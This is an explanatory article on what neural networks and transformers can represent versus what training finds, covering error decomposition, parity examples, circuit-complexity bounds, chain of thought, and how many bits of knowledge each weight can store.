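# What neural networks can learn in principle and what training finds in practice

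## What can it mean to say that a network "can" learn something?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The formula combines that list with the weights and returns another list, which people read as a label, a forecast or a guess at the next word. The network's architecture is the formula with the values of its weights left blank. During training, a program repeatedly changes the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

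The language models behind today's chatbots are very large networks of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its model V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports 2.8 trillion weights for a model that another Chinese company released in July 2026. Training sets these weights automatically, and whether there is a limit to what it can put into them depends a good deal on what "can" means.

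### Networks and how they train

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds an adjustable number called a bias (which also counts as a weight), and passes the sum through a fixed function with a bend in it. A common choice is relu(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Without the bend, they would add nothing to what the network can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

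Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, for example the average squared gap between the output and the correct answer. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the program moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

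Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The weights start out small and random. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out in the 1980s that if the weights all started equal, the hidden units would always receive identical corrections and could never learn different jobs.

Computing the exact gradient for a single step requires a pass through all the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch, so each step takes less computation but its direction is only roughly right. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent is the simplest; large models use more elaborate ones such as Adam or Muon, which DeepSeek chose for V4.

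People want a network to generalise, that is, to give good outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. A low loss on the training examples is only a means to that end. A table that stored every training example would have a training loss of zero but be of no use for any other input.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. At each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position whose numbers may be used there, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of those numbers. A small network of ordinary units then processes each position separately. After a stack of such layers, the model uses the numbers at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is low when the model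 assigned a high probability to the actual next token.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a learning system by its architecture, data, loss and update rule, and stress that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. Learning is still hard to understand because of how the four parts interact.

### Where the error of a trained network comes from

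Suppose a trained network makes more errors than its owner would like. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess into parts by comparing four predictors. Write E(f) for the average loss of a predictor f over all the inputs it might meet, seen or unseen. Let

- f\* be the best predictor of any kind,
- f_F be the best one in the family F, here the architecture with ideal weights,
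- f_n be the member of the family with the lowest loss on the n training examples,
- f̃ be the predictor that training actually returned.

Then

E(f̃) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)]

The brackets hold the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, in that order. The equation is true because the intermediate terms cancel (Bottou and Bousquet average it over the random draw of the training set). For example, if the losses were 1.60 for f\*, 1.65 for f_F, 1.75 for f_n and 1.90 for f̃, the network would be 0.30 worse than the best possible predictor. Of that, 0.05 would come from the architecture, 0.10 from having too few examples, and 0.15 from training that stopped short of the best weights for those examples. No predictor could remove the remaining 1.60, because some outcomes are partly random and even f\* gets them wrong. Jiao,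 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call this minimum loss the Bayes risk.

A larger family of functions, such as a wider network, lowers the approximation error, but it takes more computing time and tends to raise the estimation error, since more functions fit the same examples. More examples lower the estimation error, and more careful minimisation lowers the optimisation error, but both also take more time. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one may as well minimise thoroughly. Bottou and Bousquet show that when time is scarce, it can be better to minimise less thoroughly and use the time saved to process more examples. In their comparison of four methods, the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best results on new data.

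That comparison assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have. Bottou and Bousquet also assume that f_n is unique. An over-parameterised network, one with many more weights than it needs to fit its training data, usually has a great many weight settings with the same minimal training loss, and these can behave differently on unseen inputs. The setting that training reaches therefore matters as much as how low the loss gets, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the choice among solutions as part of the theory of optimisation. Jiao and colleagues instead define the optimisation error as the gap in training loss alone, so it can never be negative. It can be negative under Bottou and Bousquet's definition, because stopping training early sometimes helps on new data.

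Much of the theory sets aside one or more of these terms. Jiao and colleagues note that analyses built around a family of functions often assume perfect minimisation. For transformers, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the literature has studied expressivity (what some setting of the weights can compute) rather than learnability. A theorem that a network "can" compute something is therefore usually about f_F and involves no training.

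### An example small enough to check by hand

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Parity is awkward to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer.

For strings of four bits, let s be the number of ones. A network with one hidden layer of four units can compute

relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1) + 2 relu(s − 2) − 2 relu(s − 3)

There are sixteen possible strings but only five possible values of s, so the check is short.

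| s | relu(s) | relu(s − 1) | relu(s − 2) | relu(s − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0 |

Each hidden unit puts a weight of 1 on all four bits, so it receives their sum, s. The biases are 0, −1, −2 and −3, and the output weights are 1, −2, 2 and −2. The first unit makes the output rise with s. The second switches on at s = 1 and makes the output fall at the same rate, the third makes it rise again from s = 2, and the fourth makes it fall again from s = 3. The output is therefore 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even.

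For longer strings, *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that N hidden units suffice for N bits, again by using the sum of the inputs. A cruder construction in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) matches units to particular configurations of the bits instead, and needs 2^k units for k bits. For thirty bits, that is over a billion units rather than thirty.

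A function is representable by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, and one way to prove this is to work out such weights by hand. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) establishes representability before its main argument, to rule out the possibility that training fails simply because no such weights exist.

The table does not show that training would arrive at these weights. For four bits, training can arrive at them or at something very close. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units, using a smooth S-shaped function in place of relu, and reached a solution after showing it each of the sixteen strings 2,825 times. Its hidden units counted the zeros in the input, and their output weights alternated in sign, much as above. However, *A Tale of Two Circuits* gives a four-unit construction for the parity of three bits in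 a longer string and reports that its trained networks do not find it. This is not a serious problem if training finds another solution, but for long strings gradient descent often finds none.

### Four kinds of "cannot"

Suppose, then, that a network has failed to learn some function. There are at least four different facts that this could reflect.

A network may be unable to learn a function because of a representation limit, meaning that no setting of the weights for its architecture and size computes the function. More data or computing cannot help in that case. For example, a network without a hidden layer cannot compute parity even for two bits. It outputs "odd" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and "even" when it is below. Getting 00 right requires b < 0, while getting 10 and 01 right requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these last two inequalities and subtracting b gives w₁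 + w₂ + b > −b > 0, so the network wrongly outputs "odd" for 11.

A learner faces a data limit when the data leave more than one answer possible. For example, if a learner sees fifteen of the sixteen four-bit strings with their parities, two Boolean functions fit everything it has seen but differ on the sixteenth string. No learner could know which function is meant, though it could guess, and prior assumptions make guessing easier. A data limit therefore always depends on what the learner assumes. If it can assume that the answer is the parity of some subset of the four bits, the labels of the four strings containing a single 1 are enough to identify the subset.

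In other cases the data do determine the answer, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) discusses a standard example of this computational limit. Imagine n people, where n is a million, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is acquainted. Someone then picks k of them at random and introduces them all to one another, and the task is to find that group from the list of acquaintances. If k is below about 2 log₂ n, here roughly 40, groups of mutual acquaintances of that size also arise by chance, so the planted group can't be identified. Above that size an exhaustive search would find it, but would take far too long to run. The known fast algorithms need k to be on the order of √n, or about 1,000. For groups between 40 and 1,000, the data determine the answer but no practical way to find it is known.

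The boundary at 40 is firmer than the boundary at 1,000. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states that "no algorithm can succeed" below the information threshold, whereas "no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds" below the computational one. Wein states that the tools to prove such hardness outright are lacking. So a computational limit is usually a well-supported conjecture, and a better algorithm could remove it.

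Finally, the training method may miss good weights even when they exist, the data determine the answer, and there is a feasible way to find it. This is an optimiser limit. Rumelhart and colleagues found a small example when they trained networks hundreds of times on the parity of two bits, with all four strings in the training data. Twice, a network with two hidden units got stuck giving the right answer for two strings and 0.5 for the other two, and more training only made the weights larger. It escaped when they raised the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.5.

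In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a network can fit n training examples of d numbers each exactly with one hidden layer of only 2n/d smooth units. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does badly on networks that narrow. A variant that keeps the hidden weights close to their starting values does much better.

Of the four limits, a representation limit shows up as approximation error and a data limit as estimation error. The other two both show up as optimisation error, so we cannot tell from a large optimisation error whether the problem is hard for every algorithm or only for the one that was run.

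All four can look alike from the outside. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) begin *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* with an engineer whose network never reaches a reasonable accuracy. The network may be overfitting, gradient descent may be unable to get across a rugged loss surface, or there may be no suitable weights. They prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for strings of every length, whatever its weights, and that two layers are the minimum. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, take parity as the standard case of a function that transformers can represent but fail to learn in practice. Someone could sum up either result as "transformers cannot learn parity", but an extra layer removes the first obstacle and may not help with the second.

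The same ambiguity appears in research on composition, the chaining of one function after another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that transformers can easily express such chains but learn them badly, and lists theoretical explanations based on expressivity, the number of examples required and computational cost. The remedy depends on which explanation applies, so it is worth finding out before paying for a bigger model or more data.

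There must be some bound on what a model with trillions of weights can learn, if only because a finite number of weights, each stored to finite precision, has a finite number of settings. It is far less obvious how high that bound is, how close training comes to it, and which of the four limits stops today's models first.

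## What can a network compute if its weights may be chosen freely?

A representation limit is a limit on what a network can compute with any weights, whether or not training could find them. Classic results show that ordinary networks can compute almost anything, given enough units. A transformer that has to handle texts of every length is more limited, though part of this conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture.

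### The universal approximation theorem

George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved the classic result at the end of the 1980s. Take a continuous function f whose inputs are lists of d numbers from a closed and bounded set K, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some number of units N, with suitable weights, gives

| f(x) − [c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)] | < ε for every x in K

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function σ. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that, with enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial. A polynomial σ fails because it limits the degree of the network's output. If σ(z) = z², for example, the output is a polynomial of degree at most two, however many units the network has.

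With a single input and relu units, the theorem amounts to approximating a curve with straight segments. Each unit changes the slope at one point. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, N segments of equal width can stay within 1/(4N²) of the curve, so ten segments are enough for an error of at most 0.0025 everywhere.

A continuous network cannot stay close to a function that jumps, and the guarantee covers only inputs in K. A ReLU network can follow a sine wave closely over a thousand periods, but somewhere beyond them its output becomes a straight line.

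The size N is chosen after the function and the tolerance, so no network of a given size is universal. The theorem shows that a large enough architecture can make the approximation error as small as one likes. It does not cover the estimation error or the optimisation error, because it involves no training examples and no procedure for finding the weights. Newer theorems of this type often leave the size open too. *Universal Approximation Theorem for Input-Connected Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) gives an exact condition for universality in a variant architecture, but lists the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy as an open problem.

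That number can be enormous. If one input needs ten segments, the same method divides the space of d inputs into 10^d cells, and for a hundred inputs that is more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many functions have enough structure to avoid this, though sometimes only if the network has another layer. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran et al.) proves that for some functions, a network with one hidden layer must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while a network with two represents the same functions efficiently. This holds even when the required accuracy, the steepness of the function and the size of the domain stay fixed.

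A large enough network can compute any function of n bits exactly, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that the size of the naive construction grows exponentially with n. Parity can be computed with only n units. Most functions cannot be computed by such small networks, because there are far more functions than settings of a modest number of weights.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers can exactly compute any function on real numbers that a deeper relu network can. These functions are continuous and made of flat pieces. The result refutes a conjecture that some of them, such as the maximum of n numbers, need about log₂ n hidden layers. However, using only two hidden layers can require many more units. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of order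 n² to compute the maximum of n numbers. For a thousand numbers, that is around a million units, up to a constant factor. A deeper network can compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes ten hidden layers and a few thousand units.

### Universality depends on the architecture

A seemingly small change to the formula can destroy universality. Some applications need a network whose output is always a convex function of its input, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Input-convex networks guarantee this by allowing only non-negative weights on the outputs of hidden units. Ideally, they could approximate every convex function.

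Convex relu networks of a fixed depth can approximate any convex function of one input if their layers are wide enough. Peyré (2026) shows in *Convex neural networks* that no fixed depth is enough for two inputs, however wide the layers are. His simplest counterexample is max(0, x, y) on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Every convex relu network with one hidden layer is off by at least 1/12 somewhere on that square.

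The proof uses seven points. Take the triangle with corners p = (−1, 0), q = (0, −1) and r = (1, 1), and for any function h compute

D(h) = h(p) + h(q) + h(r) + 3h(centre) − 2 × (sum of h at the three midpoints of the sides)

D is zero for a flat function and never negative for a single relu unit, so adding up units with non-negative weights cannot make it negative. The values of f are 0, 0 and 1 at the corners, 0 at the centre, and 0, ½ and ½ at the midpoints, so D(f) = 1 − 2 = −1. The network's D therefore differs from the target's by at least 1. Since the coefficients in D add up to 12 in absolute size, the network's error must be at least 1/12 at one or more of the seven points.

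Geometrically, each unit puts a crease along an entire line, and non-negative weights cannot cancel any part of it. The target has three creases that end where they meet. An ordinary network can use negative weights to subtract the unwanted half of each crease. A second hidden layer also lets a convex network represent the target exactly, since relu(relu(x − y) + y) = max(0, x, y). But Peyré then gives a function with four flat pieces that two hidden layers cannot represent, and he proves that a similar counterexample exists for every fixed depth. Convex networks become universal only if the depth can grow with the accuracy, for instance by adding one flat piece per layer.

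This is strictly a limit on what the network can represent, though it may be mild in practice. Peyré notes that the unavoidable error can be too small to see in a plot.

### Why one pass of a transformer lies in TC0

Unlike the networks above, a transformer has to use the same weights for inputs of every length. Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to determine which problems one fixed set of weights can solve for all lengths n.

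A circuit consists of gates joined by wires, which carry bits from the input to a single output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth is constant and whose size grows only polynomially with the number of input bits n (as n² or n³, for example). A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Fixing some of its inputs at 0 or 1 turns it into a threshold gate, which tests whether at least k of the other inputs are 1. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes TC0 as a rough theoretical model of neural networks in general.

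*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that place a single pass of a transformer in TC0. The proofs apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers in which every number has a precision of order log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. The argument replaces the transformer with a circuit, part by part, and is simplest when the list of numbers at each position has a fixed length.

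1. Most operations involve only one or two positions, for example computing an attention score or running the small network of ordinary units. Each depends on some multiple of log n bits, say c log₂ n. Those bits have only n^c possible values, so a table with n^c rows covers every case, and a circuit of constant depth can look up the answer.
2. Attention also has to average numbers from up to n positions, which is too much for a table. But each number has only polynomially many possible values, so the circuit can write the number v as v ones on a bundle of wires. Threshold gates then count the ones in all the bundles together: one gate tests for at least one, the next for at least two, and so on. The count is the sum. Another table divides it by the total of the attention weights.
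3. All positions work in parallel, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Each layer adds a constant depth, and the number of layers does not depend on n.

Step 2 uses the majority gates. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates form a smaller class, AC0, and provably cannot compute a majority.

The result depends on numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once the text length n is large enough, so the model can no longer spread its attention evenly. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that its power then drops to AC0. Unlimited precision would raise it well above TC0, but is unrealistic. With precision of order log n, transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the lists of numbers inside the model may lengthen polynomially with n, so the bound is essentially tight.

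### What seems to lie outside

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of n rearrangements. A person can work out where each cup ends up by keeping track of the current order, which is one of only 120 possibilities, and updating it after each instruction. This takes n steps in sequence. A parallel method can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about log₂ n rounds. Nobody knows how to do this in a constant number of rounds with polynomially many gates.

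David Barrington proved in 1989 that the cup problem, which requires composing permutations of five objects, is complete for the class NC1, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. "Complete" means that a constant-depth solution to the cup problem would yield one for every problem in NC1. So if a transformer could solve the cup problem in one pass at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but this is unproven, so the limit on transformers is conditional.

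Relying on old open questions in complexity theory was risky in the autumn of 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 major problems, and that one of the results was a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Later that month, an algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which researchers had based many other hardness results. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm.

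No one appears to have proved or disproved TC0 ≠ NC1 as of early December. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open even the question of whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The nearest result since then is Anthropic's November proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic circuits. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow judges that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC0 and NC1.

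Some limits on transformers can be proved without assuming any conjecture. For example, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. They count how many bits of an input would change the answer if flipped, and average over all inputs. For parity this average is n, the number of input bits. For any function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity under fairly realistic conditions, with ordinary attention and position numbers of manageable size. Parity is in TC0, so the TC0 bound is not the reason deeper transformers have trouble with it.

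### What chain of thought adds

The argument above does not apply to a model that writes intermediate text before its answer. Each new token goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the text. In the cups problem, the model can write down the new order after every instruction, so each step is a small lookup and n steps solve the problem.

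William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out in 2024 how much power a given number of steps buys. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring their results together with later ones. For precision of order log n, they come to this:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
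|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The rows for linear and polynomial length assume a simplified form of attention, which averages equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

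A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing to TC0. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof of this for a general model of step-by-step computation. If the model writes log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of two, it can write only n texts. A circuit can check every text with a separate copy of the same machinery. Each copy tests whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point and whether the text leads to "yes". The circuit outputs "yes" if any text passes both tests. The copies run in parallel, so the depth hardly grows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about n^17 texts, which is still polynomial, but the circuit would be far too large to build.

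The linear and polynomial rows come from simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of rules, an unlimited tape of cells that each hold a symbol, and a head that reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The next step depends on the symbol now under the head, which no token records directly. So the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, uses attention to find the most recent step at which the head was there, and copies the symbol written at that step.

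A chain of thought with polynomially many steps still has computational limits. It can compute the determinant of a matrix, which a computer can find in polynomial time. The permanent has the same formula without the alternating signs, but computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. A polynomial chain of thought therefore cannot compute the permanent unless standard assumptions in complexity theory fail. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) makes the same point about the harder problem in similar pairs of counting problems.

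### Turing completeness and its assumptions

A model of computation is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, and therefore run any algorithm. People sometimes cite proofs that neural networks are Turing complete as evidence that networks have no limits in principle. What these proofs show about a network's limits depends on where the network stores the contents of the Turing machine's tape, which is its unbounded memory.

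In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved Turing completeness for networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs. Such a network can store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a single number. To put a bit b on top of a stack of stored bits, the network replaces x with x/4 + (2b + 1)/4. To read the top bit, it checks whether x is above one half, and a similar formula removes the bit. Only a few units are necessary, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves Turing completeness at a width of four. But each stored bit takes two binary digits. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it could hold about a dozen bits of tape before rounding destroyed the rest.

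Early proofs for transformers also assumed unlimited precision. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) lists one from 2021 that also assumes hard attention, in which a position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues, which Kolaitis and Sengupta cite, needs only ordinary softmax attention and precision of order log n. It uses the text the model has written as the tape, so it assumes unlimited memory instead of unlimited precision. A computation of a billion steps needs a billion tokens, and the model must be able to read all of them. The precision must also keep growing, though slowly.

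Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and have a maximum text length. Without outside storage, such a model has finitely many possible states, so it is not Turing complete. The same is true of every laptop, and it is not usually considered a serious limit. In practice, the amount of memory and the number of steps the machine can run matter more. The proofs also rely on weights set by hand, so they don't show whether a trained model runs algorithms in this way.

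### How little this rules out for a finite model

The circuit bounds apply as the input length n grows without limit while the weights stay fixed. If the input length has a maximum, the bounds rule out almost nothing, because a large enough network can store the answer to every possible input.

A transformer of moderate depth may be able to solve even the cup problem for long sequences. The pairwise method combines a million rearrangements in about 20 rounds. If a transformer needs three layers per round, some choice of weights would let sixty layers do this in a single pass. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, the theorem implies that those sixty layers must fail at some length, but it doesn't give that length.

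*Seeing vs. Counting* tests models on diagrams with a few dozen parts, and stresses that the theory describes how a model's budget must grow with n, not what the model can do at n = 36. Direct arithmetic is more informative at that size. Suppose the task is to count the ways of picking lines in a diagram of 36 points so that no two lines share a point. If some valid choice of 18 lines covers every point, each subset of those lines is also valid, so there are at least 2^18, or 262,144, choices. A model that listed them one by one would need at least that many entries, though a better algorithm might need far fewer.

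Positive asymptotic results can be just as remote from practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates that the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold. Fortnow makes a related point about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks that work fine on the problems people care about.

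For any bounded task, some network has suitable weights, but that network may need too many weights for anyone to build it.

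## How much knowledge can a given number of weights hold?

The number of weights a task needs depends on how much each weight can hold. A counting argument gives an upper limit for any training method, and experiments on trained networks give lower figures.

### The counting bound

Knowledge here means information, measured in bits. Picking out one of 2^k equally likely possibilities takes k bits, so a person's birthday, which is one of 365 days, is about 8.5 bits.

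A weight stored in b bits can take 2^b values, so P such weights have 2^(bP) possible settings. One architecture therefore gives at most 2^(bP) different networks. Now suppose the network has to store N facts, each of which could equally well have been any of T values. There are T^N possible lists of facts, and each list needs its own network. So T^N can be at most 2^(bP), which means

N log₂ T ≤ bP

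In words, P weights of b bits hold at most bP bits of knowledge.

A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Specifying an arbitrary yes/no function of 41 input bits takes one bit for each of the 2^41 possible inputs, or about 2.2 × 10^12 bits. The network therefore cannot represent most such functions, however it is trained. This counting argument does not rule out functions of 40 input bits, which need only 1.1 × 10^12 bits. Each additional input bit doubles the number of bits needed, so doubling the number of weights raises the limit by only one input bit.

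This representation limit restricts how many different functions a network can represent, but it does not rule out any particular one. The parity of 41 bits also has 2^41 answers, and a network with 41 hidden units and fewer than 2,000 weights gets them all right. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a designer could even build one fixed dataset into the architecture and leave no weights to train. The bound applies only when the facts could have been different, which is why the experiments below use random data.

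The bound is also slightly too high, because different weight settings can produce the same function. For instance, reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change the network's output. For a layer of 10,000 units with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this lowers the bound by about 118,000 bits out of 3.2 billion.

### How much trained models hold

Model size also limits how low the loss can go, but the loss reflects grammar and everything else that helps to predict text, as well as facts. To count facts alone, Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models from scratch on short biographies in English. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information. A model that assigns probability q to a person's correct details scores 47.6 − log₂(1/q) bits, so random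 guessing scores zero. Learning which names occur adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held about 2 bits per weight. This was true for models from 1 million to 500 million weights, and none exceeded 2.3. For a million people, about 30 million weights were enough. With 100 appearances per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per weight. (Facts that hardly appear at all run into a data limit instead.)

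When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the architecture made little difference. Three common transformer designs all came close to 2 bits, and so did a version without the layers of ordinary units, where many researchers think transformers store facts. The other training data mattered much more. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the models held about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 appearances per fact. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced that drop from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. The weights had enough capacity for the facts even without the special token, so the drop was a failure of training.

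In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens instead of English. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. No token helps to predict another in such data, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only by memorising some of it. As the dataset grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

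The higher figure is probably due in part to the simpler task, since these models did not have to use weights for English sentences. Training length mattered here too. Every run had the same number of steps, so sequences in a larger dataset appeared less often. When training stopped, one model had stored about a fifth less than its usual total on one of the two largest datasets and almost half less on the other.

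*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Two-layer transformers trained to memorize random labels for short inputs stored about 0.785 bits per weight, which is about 5% of the bits in a 16-bit weight or 2.5% of those in a 32-bit weight. This result comes from one small architecture and one training procedure, and there is no reason to treat it as a general constant.

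The table compares the other results with the bits that the computer physically stores.

| Measurement | Bits stored per weight | Bits of knowledge per weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| The same models, rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| The same models, rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Biographies, 100 appearances | 16 | 1 | 6% |
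| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 16 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Random tokens, higher precision | 32 | 3.8 | 12% |

Rounding the biography models' weights from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced the knowledge they stored, so half the bits in each weight were evidently unused. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity by only 9%.

All these figures are lower bounds on what the architectures could hold, as Morris and colleagues say of their own, because gradient descent may not find the best weights. A measurement can also miss what a model has learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train while the rest of a language model stays fixed. On one model the adapter held at least 2.00 bits per weight. The method counts a random sequence only when encoding it takes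 fewer than 704 bits, and on some other models it measured zero for the largest dataset, although training had clearly changed something. In one case, the number of bits needed to encode a sequence had fallen from 1,068 to about 840.

Without any training, hand-coded weights can show what a network is able to store. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how to set the weights of a small block of units to store any given list of facts. If the lists of numbers representing the answers are spread out enough, the number of weights grows no faster than the counting bound requires. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) improves on this with an explicit formula that also works inside a transformer, and calls the rate at which language models store facts optimal. "Optimal" here means only that twice as many facts need about twice as many weights, so a network that used 2 of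 its 16 bits and one that used 12 would both qualify. Nobody seems to have established how much of the remaining factor of four to eight a trained network could use.

### Memorising N facts with about √N weights

Some theorems seem to imply a much larger capacity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise a label for each of N input sequences with about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. A trillion facts would then need about a million weights.

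The counting bound still applies. N sequences can be given yes/no labels in 2^N ways, so the weights must hold at least N bits in total. If there are only √N weights, each must hold about √N bits, and Kajitsuka and Sato confirm that their weights do. Storing a trillion yes/no facts this way would take a million weights of roughly a million bits each. With 16-bit weights, it would take at least 62.5 billion weights.

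Their transformer first converts each sequence into a single number. A small network assigns a value to every token, and one attention layer averages those values, which are chosen so that different sequences get clearly different averages. A very deep and narrow network then looks up the label, using a construction that Gal Vardi and colleagues published in 2022.

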